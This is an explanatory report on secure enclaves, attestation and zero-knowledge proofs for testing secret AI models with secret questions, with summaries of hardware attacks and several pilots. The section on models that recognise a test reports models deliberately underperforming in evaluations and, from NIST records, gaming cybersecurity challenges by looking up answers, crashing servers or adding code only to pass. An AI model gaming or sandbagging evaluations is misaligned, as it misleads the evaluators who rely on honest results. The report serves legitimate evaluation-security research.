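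A cannot learn where the machine is from even a genuine attestation report. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection that carries the data. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none of the seven stopped an attacker from relaying the report, which can lead a user to verify the right server but encrypt data for the wrong one. The flaw affects Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately. The three developers would tie the report to the connection by including the enclave's public key in the report, so they may also need a separate check on which machine is answering.

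### The manufacturers' response

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept the company's existing position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) ruled out mitigations for the same reason. Intel has also indicated that a software update cannot change the encryption circuit in existing processors. Users can add protection to their own programs, but The Hacker News (2025) reported that this is likely to be expensive. It also reported that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

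Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Asad and colleagues, whose company sells enclave services, think the attacks confirm that manufacturers were right to exclude physical attacks from their threat models. A bank that trusts its cloud company's guards and mainly fears hackers can accept this exclusion. The exclusion is much more serious for rival AI developers, who want an enclave because they do not trust whoever holds the machine.

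In late 2024, some of the Battering RAM researchers published BadRAM, an attack on AMD's enclaves that needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. AMD's firmware now checks for that kind of tampering when the server starts and includes the result in the attestation report. The check did not stop Battering RAM, which begins tampering only after start-up.

### Who has the machine

The manufacturers rely on the host for physical security, so the participants have to ask who will hold the server and what that holder would gain by opening it. Suppose an evaluator wants to run secret questions on A's secret model.

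| Host | Secrets the host does not already have | What it could gain by opening the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | the questions | a better score, by training on the questions or faking the result |
| The evaluator | A's weights | a copy of A's model |
| A cloud company | both | little if it only rents out servers, a lot if it also builds models |
| A neutral body | both | little for itself, but its staff or an intruder could sell them |

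If A hosts the test, its weights stay in its own building, but the evaluator has to worry that A could read the questions or fake the result. With a forged attestation, A could have a more cautious version of its model answer the questions and present the answers as coming from the version it sells. If the evaluator hosts, it can trust the result, but A has to hand its weights, its most valuable asset, to an organisation that could copy them using $159 of parts. The risk to A is greater if the evaluator is a rival developer.

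A cloud company has professional guards and would lose customers if it were caught attacking an enclave. But, as with clean rooms, it may also be a competitor that builds its own models, and its concern for its reputation won't necessarily stop every employee. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering while equipment is in transit, and governments that compel a host to give them access. The last risk depends on which country the machine is in, regardless of who owns it.

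A neutral body has the least reason to cheat, but if it tested every developer's models, it would hold the whole industry's weights in one place. Its security would have to match the best-protected developer's, and a small non-profit might struggle to pay for that.

The choice of host matters much less for the quarterly total. If B hosted the calculation and opened the machine, it would learn A's 40 and C's 15 instead of only their sum.

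### Leaked questions and leaked weights

An evaluator can usually recover from a leak of its questions by writing new ones, but this takes time and expert labour, and it does not help if the leaked questions are themselves dangerous. The worst case is a leak that nobody notices, because a dangerous model trained on the questions might then pass as safe. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using each set of questions once, or by keeping a second set off A's machines entirely.

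A developer cannot take back weights once somebody has copied them, and training a new model would still leave the thief with the old one. The thief can run the copy without the filters and monitoring that A applies to customers, and can retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse. If the model can help with serious attacks, the theft also puts the public at risk.

This difference is a reason to leave the weights with their owner and focus on protecting the questions and the result. The evaluator would then need a way to check A's machine, since A would have the opportunity and motive to tamper with it.

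### Seals, locations and new hardware

The quickest remedy is to accept attestations only from particular machines. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services have begun to verify that a server is in a secure data centre, or to accept only listed processors. If A and the evaluator listed one processor, a key stolen from any other would be useless. Such a list doesn't help if somebody opens the listed machine, and it again requires trust in the people who guard that machine.

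A tamper-evident enclosure addresses that problem. The evaluator could inspect A's server, put its own seals on it and watch it on camera throughout the test. Occasional visits would not be enough, because an attacker needs only minutes to install a device like DDRop's. Seals are better suited to protecting questions than weights. An evaluator that finds a broken seal can discard the result and write new questions, while a developer would only learn that its weights may have been stolen. Seals do not protect against software attacks such as Mior.

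Stronger enclosures respond to an intrusion, for example by erasing the keys. Manufacturers already sell some chips with such protection. In November 2026, TechPowerUp published AMD's announcement of tamper-resistant versions of its Versal AI Edge chips (*AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). These chips are not the server processors that researchers attacked, and they could not run a frontier model.

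Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a more ambitious proposal. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor that outsiders can inspect. That processor would check that the chip's work complies with agreed rules, and the enclosure would disable the chip if anybody tried to open it. The guarantees are flexible because the rules could be updated later. The parties would have to agree on who may approve updates, because a bad one could undo the protection without anyone opening the enclosure. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs don't contain such a processor, so the proposal cannot protect tests on those chips.

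Open hardware would let rivals look for mistakes themselves instead of relying on a manufacturer. Researchers have been able to analyse how AMD's security processor checks the connections inside the chip, and found ways round the check. Intel's equivalent is proprietary and undocumented, so it is hard to tell whether it is any better. With published firmware, A could also check the measurements itself. But a published design does not prove that the factory followed it, and checking a finished chip may mean destroying it. Openness would not have prevented TEE.fail or DDRop either, because they exploit deliberate trade-offs in how servers encrypt memory.

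### Repeating the test on several vendors' chips

A and the evaluator could also run the same test on an Intel server and an AMD server and accept the result only if the two agree. Suppose each server has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. An attacker would have to compromise both to fake the result, and the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But both servers hold the questions and the weights, so an attacker could steal them by compromising either one. The probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Adding a server from a third vendor would lower the risk of a faked result to 0.1% but raise the risk of a leak to about 27%.

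The real improvement in integrity would be smaller, because failures are not independent. TEE.fail and DDRop affected both Intel and AMD, and the two servers might well use the same NVIDIA GPUs. Different hardware can also round numbers differently and change a model's wording, so the evaluator would have to compare scores instead of exact answers.

Repeating only a tenth of the questions on the second machine would limit how many could leak there, but that machine would still need all the weights. If A hosts both machines, this matters little, because A already has the weights. The extra risk is then to the questions, which the evaluator can replace.

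Secret sharing reverses the trade-off. For the quarterly total, A could split its 40 into 312 and 728, which sum to 40 modulo 1,000, and send one piece to an Intel enclave and the other to an AMD enclave. An attacker would have to compromise both enclaves to read A's count, but only one to falsify the total. Splitting the data this way adds almost no computation for a sum. For a large language model, it would bring back the slowdown of multiparty computation, so a secret test of such a model still has to put readable weights and questions inside the same enclave.

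## Testing a secret model with secret questions

Between 2024 and 2026, three experiments put one party's model and another party's questions inside the same secure enclave. The first two used public models and questions. The third, which Google announced in August 2026, used a secret model and secret questions.

### Why evaluators need secrecy too

When an evaluator sends questions to a developer's machines, the developer can see the questions but keeps its weights private. In *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on Google's test, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no developer that has done the reverse and given an outside evaluator readable frontier weights so that the evaluator could protect its benchmark.

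There is evidence that leaked questions are common. A 2024 analysis of 31 models found strong signs that about half had been trained on benchmark data, and later work found that the effect on scores grows with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model. Suppose a model can answer 60% of an evaluator's 100 questions unaided, but 20 of the questions were in its training data. If it has memorised those 20, it will get them all right, along with about 48 of the other 80, and score about 68 instead of 60. On a safety test, the same leak could hide a danger, because a model trained to refuse 20 particular requests for help with a weapon may still help someone who words the request differently.

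A developer can also exploit knowledge of the scoring method. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who measures only a classifier's true positive rate. If 100 of 1,000 test messages are harmful, a filter that blocks all 1,000 gets a perfect score, because the evaluator counts only how many of the 100 harmful messages it catches.

Some developers promise certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues could not determine whether outside evaluators get the same terms, or whether anyone could verify that a developer follows them. Evaluators have little power to insist on either, because most testing is voluntary and a developer that dislikes the conditions can refuse to take part. Isaac and colleagues, writing for Google, maintain that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside evaluators' questions confidential, and they present enclaves as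 an additional safeguard.

Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private benchmarks create trust problems of their own. If only the evaluator sees the questions, nobody else can notice that some are unfair or that the answer key is wrong. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and keeping only as much secret as the subject requires. An evaluator could also publish a commitment to its questions before the test and release the questions after retiring them, so that critics could verify that it had used those questions.

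Hidden questions do not prevent selective reporting either. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention a leading developer that tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the best result. It could do the same with a double-blind test unless someone recorded every run.

### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ran the earliest of the three experiments. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (2024), Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it as a test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation without showing each other their inputs. The experiment used GPT-2, an open model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology problems, in place of the institute's secret questions.

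The organisations used PySyft, OpenMined's software for running code on data that the programmer is not allowed to see, to coordinate the test. Each organisation set up its own server, which held its real asset and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. The enclave, an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, was in Microsoft's cloud. Staff had to change the firewall rules, with approval from both sides, before the three machines could communicate.

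A researcher wrote the test code using the mock model and mock questions, then submitted it with rules on how the enclave could use the real model and questions and who would get the results. Both organisations read the code, checked the enclave's attestation and signed their approval. The servers then sent the real model and questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the test, returned the results to the researcher, and shut down.

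Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on the same call. The transfer, computation and delivery of results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people accounted for about 96% of the time. That share would be smaller for a large model and thousands of questions, since the computation would take longer while the code could stay the same. But the 28 minutes leave out the time each organisation needed to get internal permission. The team had named that time as one of its measures of success but published no figure for it.

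The code that Anthropic and the institute approved revealed the model's whole architecture. That did no harm with GPT-2, whose design is public, but a developer would not accept it for a current model. The participants also found the technical details of attestation hard to follow and asked for something like the padlock icon that web browsers use to mark a secure connection.

### Attestable Audits and the link to the customer

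A customer has no use for a test result that belongs to a different model from the one answering its questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that covers the customer as well as the developer and the auditor. The researchers, at the University of Cambridge, divided it into three stages:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too big for the enclave that will test it, the developer first loads it into another enclave, which compresses it by storing each weight less precisely. This is called quantisation. The enclave signs a statement linking the fingerprint of the full model to that of the compressed one.
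2. **Audit.** The auditor agrees the test code and questions with a regulator but does not show them to the developer. A fresh enclave starts and attests to its software. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation, then send in their material encrypted. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps untrusted code away from the rest of the system, and releases a single overall result. It signs a statement tying that result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
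3. **Use.** A third enclave serves the model to customers. It downloads the audit statement from the log, calculates the fingerprint of the model that the developer has loaded, and shuts down if the two do not match. With each answer, the customer receives a signed statement covering the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

If A changed a single weight after the audit, the fingerprint would change and the third enclave would not run the model. A customer who got a dangerous answer could take the signed statement to a regulator as proof that the answer came from an audited model.

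Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which ran only on CPUs. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (toxic language). For comparison, they ran the same tests without an enclave on two ordinary CPU machines and on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

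| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much per token as the ordinary four-core machine, although it was only 10% slower. Most of the difference was rent, because the enclave needed a machine with extra cores for the host system. By the paper's own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary four-core machine with the GPU. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

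This overhead comes more from running on CPUs than from using enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU enclave might reduce it to about five times, and the overhead measured on NVIDIA's newer chips has since been far lower.

The model's lower accuracy in the enclave is a more lasting problem. The enclave could hold only a version of Llama compressed to 4 bits per weight, which answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. (The GPU run also allowed longer inputs, so compression may not explain the whole gap.) The preparation stage lets a developer serve the full model based on an audit of the compressed one, so an audit for a dangerous skill could understate what customers can get from the full model. The signed statement would prove where the compressed version came from, but not that the two behave alike.

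Neither the model nor the questions were secret, so the prototype did not show whether wary organisations would accept the arrangement. They would have had to trust Amazon, which both designs the Nitro hardware and runs the machines.

### The 2026 test of a Google model

The 2026 pilot was the one that put real secrets at risk. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from its 2025 range. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI systems, tested it with unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

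The AILuminate questions came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons had commissioned the questions under strict non-disclosure agreements and had not circulated them even within its own working groups. AVERI's staff encrypted the questions, then decrypted and judged the model's answers. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the questions nor the answers.

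Both tests ran in Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel TDX processor and one H100. Trask, Messing and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code. They agree to work together.
2. One of them rents the enclave and starts it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other advantage.
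3. Each asks the enclave for an attestation of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the questions. If the model has a standard interface, they can skip this.
5. Each uploads its real assets and its code, with any secret passages of the code blacked out for the other side. The enclave will not run any code until both have approved it.
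6. Each reads what it can see of the other's code, along with the enclave's assurance about the blacked-out passages, and decides whether to approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever of them they chose in advance.

The mock versions let both sides find most of their mistakes before anything secret enters the enclave. An evaluator that has never seen A's model can't otherwise tell whether its code will work with the model. A mock model could accept text and return meaningless text in the right format, and a mock benchmark could have invented questions in the right columns.

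The blacked-out code in steps 5 and 6 is the main advance on the 2024 pilot, which revealed the model's architecture. Suppose A's code contains a secret way of combining numbers inside the model. A can build any such method from elementary operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, which are available in open-source libraries and reveal nothing secret. A tool called syft-restrict checks the blacked-out code against an allow-list of operations that cannot send data over a network. The evaluator learns that the code uses only permitted operations, but not which ones or in what order. This is enough to show that the code cannot send the questions to A. The evaluator can hide its scoring method in the same way.

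This check limits where the data can go, but it does not prove that the hidden code does what its owner claims. Code that only adds and multiplies can still recognise a certain style of question and make the model's answer more cautious, much as Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test. Data can also leave the enclave in the results. If the evaluator's hidden code can read the weights directly, it could write some of them into the results file without opening a network connection. The two sides can reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on a short, fixed format for the results.

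### The pilot's claims and its stated limits

Google's announcement says that the evaluator cannot see Gemini's weights and Google cannot see the questions, and it describes the evidence as cryptographic. Trask, Messing and colleagues make similar claims in their abstract, but towards the end of the report they list three ways the pilot fell short of their design.

Under the design, the evaluator must be able to read the developer's code or check it against the allow-list. Gemini's code depends on Google's own versions of some operations, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering for the project. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted that some of the code that handled the questions could not be inspected and was not on the allow-list.

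Outsiders are also supposed to be able to rebuild the enclave's software and get the same measurement. Google publishes the source code of the operating system it uses for such enclaves, along with the expected measurements, and outside experts have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody without the keys can reproduce it.

Finally, the design has each participant verify the attestation for itself, so that nobody has to trust a central service. In the pilot, however, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google, and plan to revisit all three problems.

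### Google as developer, host and verifier

Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that the company that owns the computer and the company that made the chip would have to collude to break an enclave's protection, and that customers can usually assume they won't. They do not claim that an enclave removes the need for trust.

The argument is weaker when the cloud company also made the model under test. Ordinarily, a developer that wanted the evaluator's questions would have to persuade an independent host to help. In the pilot, the same company was both developer and host, and it had a reason to want the questions.

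Intel's processor and NVIDIA's GPU can produce signed evidence of what they are running, but AVERI relied on Google's services to verify that evidence, so the chip makers provided no independent check on Google. Google could have started an ordinary, unprotected machine and had its own service certify it as an enclave. It could also have used a real enclave and hidden code that copied out the questions in the part of the Gemini code that AVERI could not inspect. The questions are readable inside the enclave, so this would have worked without any attack on the hardware, and the attestation would still have been accurate. The pilot's design made such copying harder because the model server exchanged data with the other programs through a channel internal to the machine, but AVERI could not rule it out because it could not read all the code.

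How many companies would have to cooperate for the developer to get the questions depends on the arrangement and on whether a host can break into the chip without its maker's help. The DDRop researchers did this with Intel TDX a month after Google's announcement.

| Arrangement | If only the chip maker can defeat the chip | If the host can defeat it too |
|---|---|---|
| Independent host, all code checked, evaluator verifies the attestation | developer, host and chip maker | developer and host |
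| Developer's own cloud, all code checked, evaluator verifies the attestation | developer and chip maker | developer alone |
| The 2026 pilot | developer alone | developer alone |

The assumption that host and chip maker will not collude therefore did not protect the questions in the pilot, so AVERI and Singapore's institute had to trust Google. There is no sign that Google abused this trust, and risking a scandal over a small model's score would have been foolish. A deliberate leak would also have required several Google employees to cooperate, since different teams run the cloud and build the models.

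The pilot did offer good protection against accidental leaks. Questions sent through a developer's normal interface can be logged and then end up in the next model's training data without anyone intending it. In the enclave, the questions arrived encrypted on a machine that was meant to delete everything afterwards. Trask, Messing and colleagues treat accidental leaks as a serious problem in their own right, and the fact that Google filled three roles matters less when the aim is to prevent them.

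Google took much less risk than its partners. Its weights stayed in its own cloud, where its own service handled verification, so it had to trust AVERI with very little. If the developer might be tempted to cheat on a test, the evaluator would do better to use a host that doesn't build models, and should verify Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures itself.

### No published scores

The technical report and the announcements by Google and OpenMined don't give the scores for either test, the number of questions, or how long the tests took. The report cites a 2023 NVIDIA article for its claim that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computation, and includes no measurement of its own.

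The pilot is therefore evidence that several organisations could agree on such a test and complete it, but not of how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is. Scores could have shown whether keeping the questions secret made a difference. If a model did much better on AILuminate questions that had already circulated than on reserve questions of the same difficulty, it had probably been trained on the circulated ones.

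Google's claim to be first holds only for combining a commercial language model with another organisation's closed benchmark. Trask, Messing and colleagues note that MedPerf, MLCommons' medical platform, had already tested encrypted models for reading medical images inside the same type of Google enclave. The pilot used a model that fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, and the report leaves tests of much larger models, which need many GPUs, to future work.

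The report identifies legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle. That matches the 2024 timings, although the unfinished work on Gemini's code shows that engineering was an obstacle too. NIST is also working with OpenMined to run AI evaluations using PySyft, so more organisations are likely to find out which obstacle matters most.

### Whether customers get the tested model

An attestation from a double-blind test identifies only the software in the enclave at the time, not what the developer runs on its other machines. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post that proposes independent testing before each release, concedes that verifying that the tested and released versions match is "itself a nontrivial problem". The 2026 report describes no way for a Gemini user to check this.

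Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier, which need not reveal anything about the model. This would help an honest developer avoid confusion, but a dishonest one could give two different models the same identifier. The Cambridge protocol prevents this by calculating the identifier from the weights.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to enclaves with GPUs. It uses property attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which program ran and what it did with particular inputs. A "proof of evaluation" contains the fingerprints of the model, the test questions, the score and the tokenizer, which is the software that divides text into tokens. A "proof of inference" contains the fingerprints of a user's prompt, the model, the tokenizer and the answer. A customer who finds the same model fingerprint in both knows that the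 tested weights produced the answer, without seeing the weights. On an Intel TDX machine with an H100, the extra measurements added less than 11% to the time of common operations, compared with running them in the same enclave without measurements.

If A fine-tunes its model after the audit by training it further on a small dataset, the enclave can sign a statement linking the fingerprints of the old model, the new data and the new model. A regulator could then follow these statements from the audited version to the one on sale and see what A did to the model. The old score would not automatically apply to the new version, so the regulator would have to decide which changes require another test.

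Training data are harder to fingerprint because they are often too large for the enclave's protected memory. They stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could alter them after the enclave had measured them. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore fingerprint each record, together with its position, as the enclave reads it, and multiply the fingerprints together. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, the enclave can read the records in random order, as training programs normally do, and still get the same final value. This can be slow, and calculating statistics on a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332. In principle, an enclave could use the same technique to attest that it had searched a model's training data and found none of the evaluator's questions. That would address contamination directly, although the paper does not define that property.

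All these methods require the developer to serve the model from enclaves, so a company that tests in an enclave but serves customers from ordinary machines provides no such proof. Zero-knowledge proofs can link the tested model to the served one without special hardware, but they require much more computation. Even if the weights match, the served model may behave differently, because the developer can put different filters around it, give it different standing instructions or change how it samples its answers. An audit of the product would need the enclave to measure those settings too.

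### Models that recognise a test

Even when the questions are hidden from the developer, the model has to read them to answer. Some models have expressed suspicion during evaluations that they were being tested. A model that suspects a test may not change its behaviour, but Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform in evaluations.

A double-blind test prevents the developer from training the model to recognise the questions, because the developer has never seen them. The model may still recognise that it is being tested if a request looks artificial, or if it has no internet connection and no history with the user. Evaluators can make their questions more like ordinary use, and an enclave makes this neither easier nor harder.

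An enclave that blocks outside connections prevents some cheating. NIST searched its records of past evaluations and found that models had looked up answers to cybersecurity challenges on the internet, which they could not do inside such an enclave. Other tricks that NIST found would work just as well there, such as crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness, or adding code written only to pass the test. NIST discovered them by analysing full transcripts. A protocol that releases only an overall score, as Attestable Audits does, would count these tricks as successes, and nobody could find out. AVERI received the model's answers, so it could at least have checked them for signs of cheating.

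Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain advanced models. If a model tampered with its own weights or its sandbox, they write, the enclave's measurement would no longer match and the machine would stop. This would require the enclave to keep measuring its contents while it runs. Ordinary attestation measures software when it is loaded, so the measurement does not reflect later changes in memory.

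### Conversations, tools and access to the model's insides

A fixed list of questions suits the double-blind format because both sides can approve all the code before the test begins. Red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a model misbehave, is less predictable because testers decide what to try next after reading the model's answers. If every new idea required new code and another joint review at the speed of the 2024 pilot, ten rounds would take about four and a half hours of meetings.

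The two sides could avoid this by approving a simple chat program once. The tester's messages would then be data rather than code and would need no further approval. But A could not check whether the tester was staying within the agreed bounds, which is one of the assurances that Bucknall and colleagues say developers want. A could have the approved program limit the number of messages, so that a rival could not collect enough answers to train a copy of the model.

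Tests of AI agents are harder to run in an enclave. An agent may need to browse the web or operate other computers, and the test questions could leak through each outside connection. The evaluator can simulate a network inside the enclave instead, but it must fit in the same protected machine as the model, and the developer must approve much more code.

Trask, Messing and colleagues list several evaluations that normally require access to a model's weights, including probing its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while answering) and steering the model by changing them. An evaluator could in principle send the code for such a test into the enclave and take out only a summary, but to write that code, the evaluator needs to know something about the architecture that the developer is trying to hide. OpenMined has been working on software that would let evaluators write these tests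 without seeing the full design.

Even modest access to a model can reveal details of its design. An evaluator who can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token can learn in one run that it has, for example, a 70% chance of answering correctly, instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. Bucknall and colleagues recommend such access because it makes results more precise, but they note that outsiders have used these probabilities to work out the width of a model's hidden layers. They would handle that risk with a legal agreement. In an enclave, the approved code could calculate the score from the probabilities and then discard them.

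Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do also need a version without its safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. An enclave can keep that version from getting out, but only the developer can supply it, and the evaluator cannot independently check that all the safeguards have been removed.

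## Zero-knowledge proofs about a model

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of a chip's signature to show that answers came from a particular model, so the other party does not have to trust the chip's manufacturer or the machine's host. Proving what a large language model computed takes tens of times as much work as running it, while attestation in a secure enclave can add only a few per cent.

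### From commitment to proof

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) follows the usual procedure. With A as the developer and B as a rival, it goes like this:

1. A calculates a commitment to its weights and publishes it.
2. A and B agree on the inputs, and A runs the model on them.
3. A sends B the outputs, with a proof that they came from the committed weights.
4. B checks the proof against the commitment, the inputs and the outputs.

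A can commit to billions of weights by fingerprinting them in blocks, then fingerprinting the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. If the fingerprints are plain, however, B could fingerprint every public model the same way and find out whether A's secret model is one of them. A hiding commitment prevents this by mixing in random numbers that only A knows.

The proof should have three properties. Completeness means that B accepts whenever the claim is true and A follows the procedure. Soundness means that B almost certainly rejects a false claim, however A tries to cheat. Zero knowledge means that B learns nothing except that the claim is true. To show that a system has zero knowledge, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that knows the claim but not the weights. If the simulator can produce proofs that look just like A's, then A's proofs cannot contain information about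 the weights. (The simulator may fix the random challenges in advance, which A cannot do, so it doesn't give A a way to cheat.)

Some systems offer soundness without zero knowledge. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one, built at the company MoonMath.ai, with a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 1 in 10³¹. But each proof reveals a few values from inside the calculation, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

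### Proving a score to a rival

Suppose A's model has two weights, 3 and −2. Each of B's four questions is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the model answers yes if 3x₁ − 2x₂ is above zero and no otherwise.

| Question | x₁ | x₂ | 3x₁ − 2x₂ | A's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | −7 | no | no |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | −6 | no | no |

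A's score is three out of four. To check the arithmetic without redoing every row, B picks a random number, say 5, multiplies the rows by 1, 5, 25 and 125, and adds up each column. The totals are 59 for x₁, 451 for x₂ and −725 for the results. Since 3 × 59 − 2 × 451 is also −725, the results pass the check. If A had changed the 2 in the third row to −2 to gain a mark, the results would have added up to −825 and failed.

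A false set of results can pass for at most three values of B's random number, because the error is a polynomial of degree at most three, which has at most three roots. If B chooses among about 2.1 billion numbers, the size of Sable's basic number system, the chance that A's false results pass is about 1 in 700 million. Real systems draw their challenges from far larger sets.

B needed the weights for this check, but a zero-knowledge proof is meant to hide them. In a real proof, A does the arithmetic, B checks it against the commitment, and random masks hide the intermediate values. Non-linear steps, such as turning −7 into "no", usually become lookups, in which A proves that the pair (−7, no) appears in a table both sides have agreed on. One Sable proof for a text of 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups. B doesn't have to be present, since A can derive the random number from a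 fingerprint of everything it has already committed to. This prevents A from picking a convenient number and lets anybody check the proof later.

The answers still leak a little, because each yes or no narrows down what A's weights could be. A could reveal only the score, but it would need B's answer key to prove the score.

### A still sees the questions

A cannot multiply 3 by x₁ without knowing x₁, so B has to give A its questions. The proof therefore solves only half of the double-blind problem, because it hides the weights from B but doesn't hide the test from A. The 2026 pilot with a Google model was designed to keep the model's owner from reading the test.

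B should therefore get A's commitment before sending the questions. If A had seen the questions first, it could have committed to the weights 1 and −2, which get all four right. A still reads the questions after committing, so B can use them only once. Hiding them would require running A's model on encrypted or secret-shared questions and proving that calculation as well, so the computation needed for the proof would add to the slowdown from multiparty computation.

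### The cost since 2024

Early proofs for language models were slow. ZKML, a 2024 system, needed about an hour on 128 virtual processors for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. The same year, Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, which ran on a GPU and handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. In early 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues estimated in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that such proofs still took thousands of times as much computation as running the model.

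| System | Model (parameters) | Text per run | Processor | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 (13 billion) | 2,048 tokens | one A100 | 803 s | yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 (124 million) | not stated | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 24 × 1,024 tokens | one H100 | 223 s | yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 4,096 tokens | one RTX Pro 6000 | 92.5 s | no |

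Solberg, who compiled most of these figures, divides each time by the number of parameters and tokens. By that measure FlashProve needs about a fiftieth of zkLLM's time. Some of the gain comes from a newer GPU. The calculation also counts only the 16 billion parameters that Maverick uses for each token.

FlashProve comes from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which announced it in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists eight authors. Roy Rinberg and Alex Allain work at Anthropic, two others belonged to its fellowship programmes, and the other four are cryptographers at MIT and the Swiss university EPFL, one of whom also works for the proof company StarkWare. They tested FlashProve on a third party's compressed version of a public Meta model, so the test involved no secret weights.

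Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives the practical figures. The provider takes about 39 minutes to make a hiding commitment, which then serves about 16 million requests. Each request gets an 18.8-megabyte proof, which a client can check in 21 seconds on one processor core. Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Pogorelec (2026) reports the same range in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Song (2026), an independent researcher with no stated connection to Anthropic, reports 71 to 93 times in *FlashProve-Next*, a separate project. Song's baseline is the time that a server with eight H100s takes to process the input, before it starts writing an answer.

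Suppose B sends A 1,000 multiple-choice questions for a model like Maverick. FlashProve handles 24 at a time, so the proofs would take 42 runs and about 2.6 hours on one H100. B would download 19 gigabytes of proofs and need almost six hours to check them on a single core, though it could split the work across many. The same test under secure multiparty computation, on a conventional model of similar size, would take a projected four and a half days. The comparison is uneven, because multiparty computation would also hide the questions, and Maverick needs less computation since it uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

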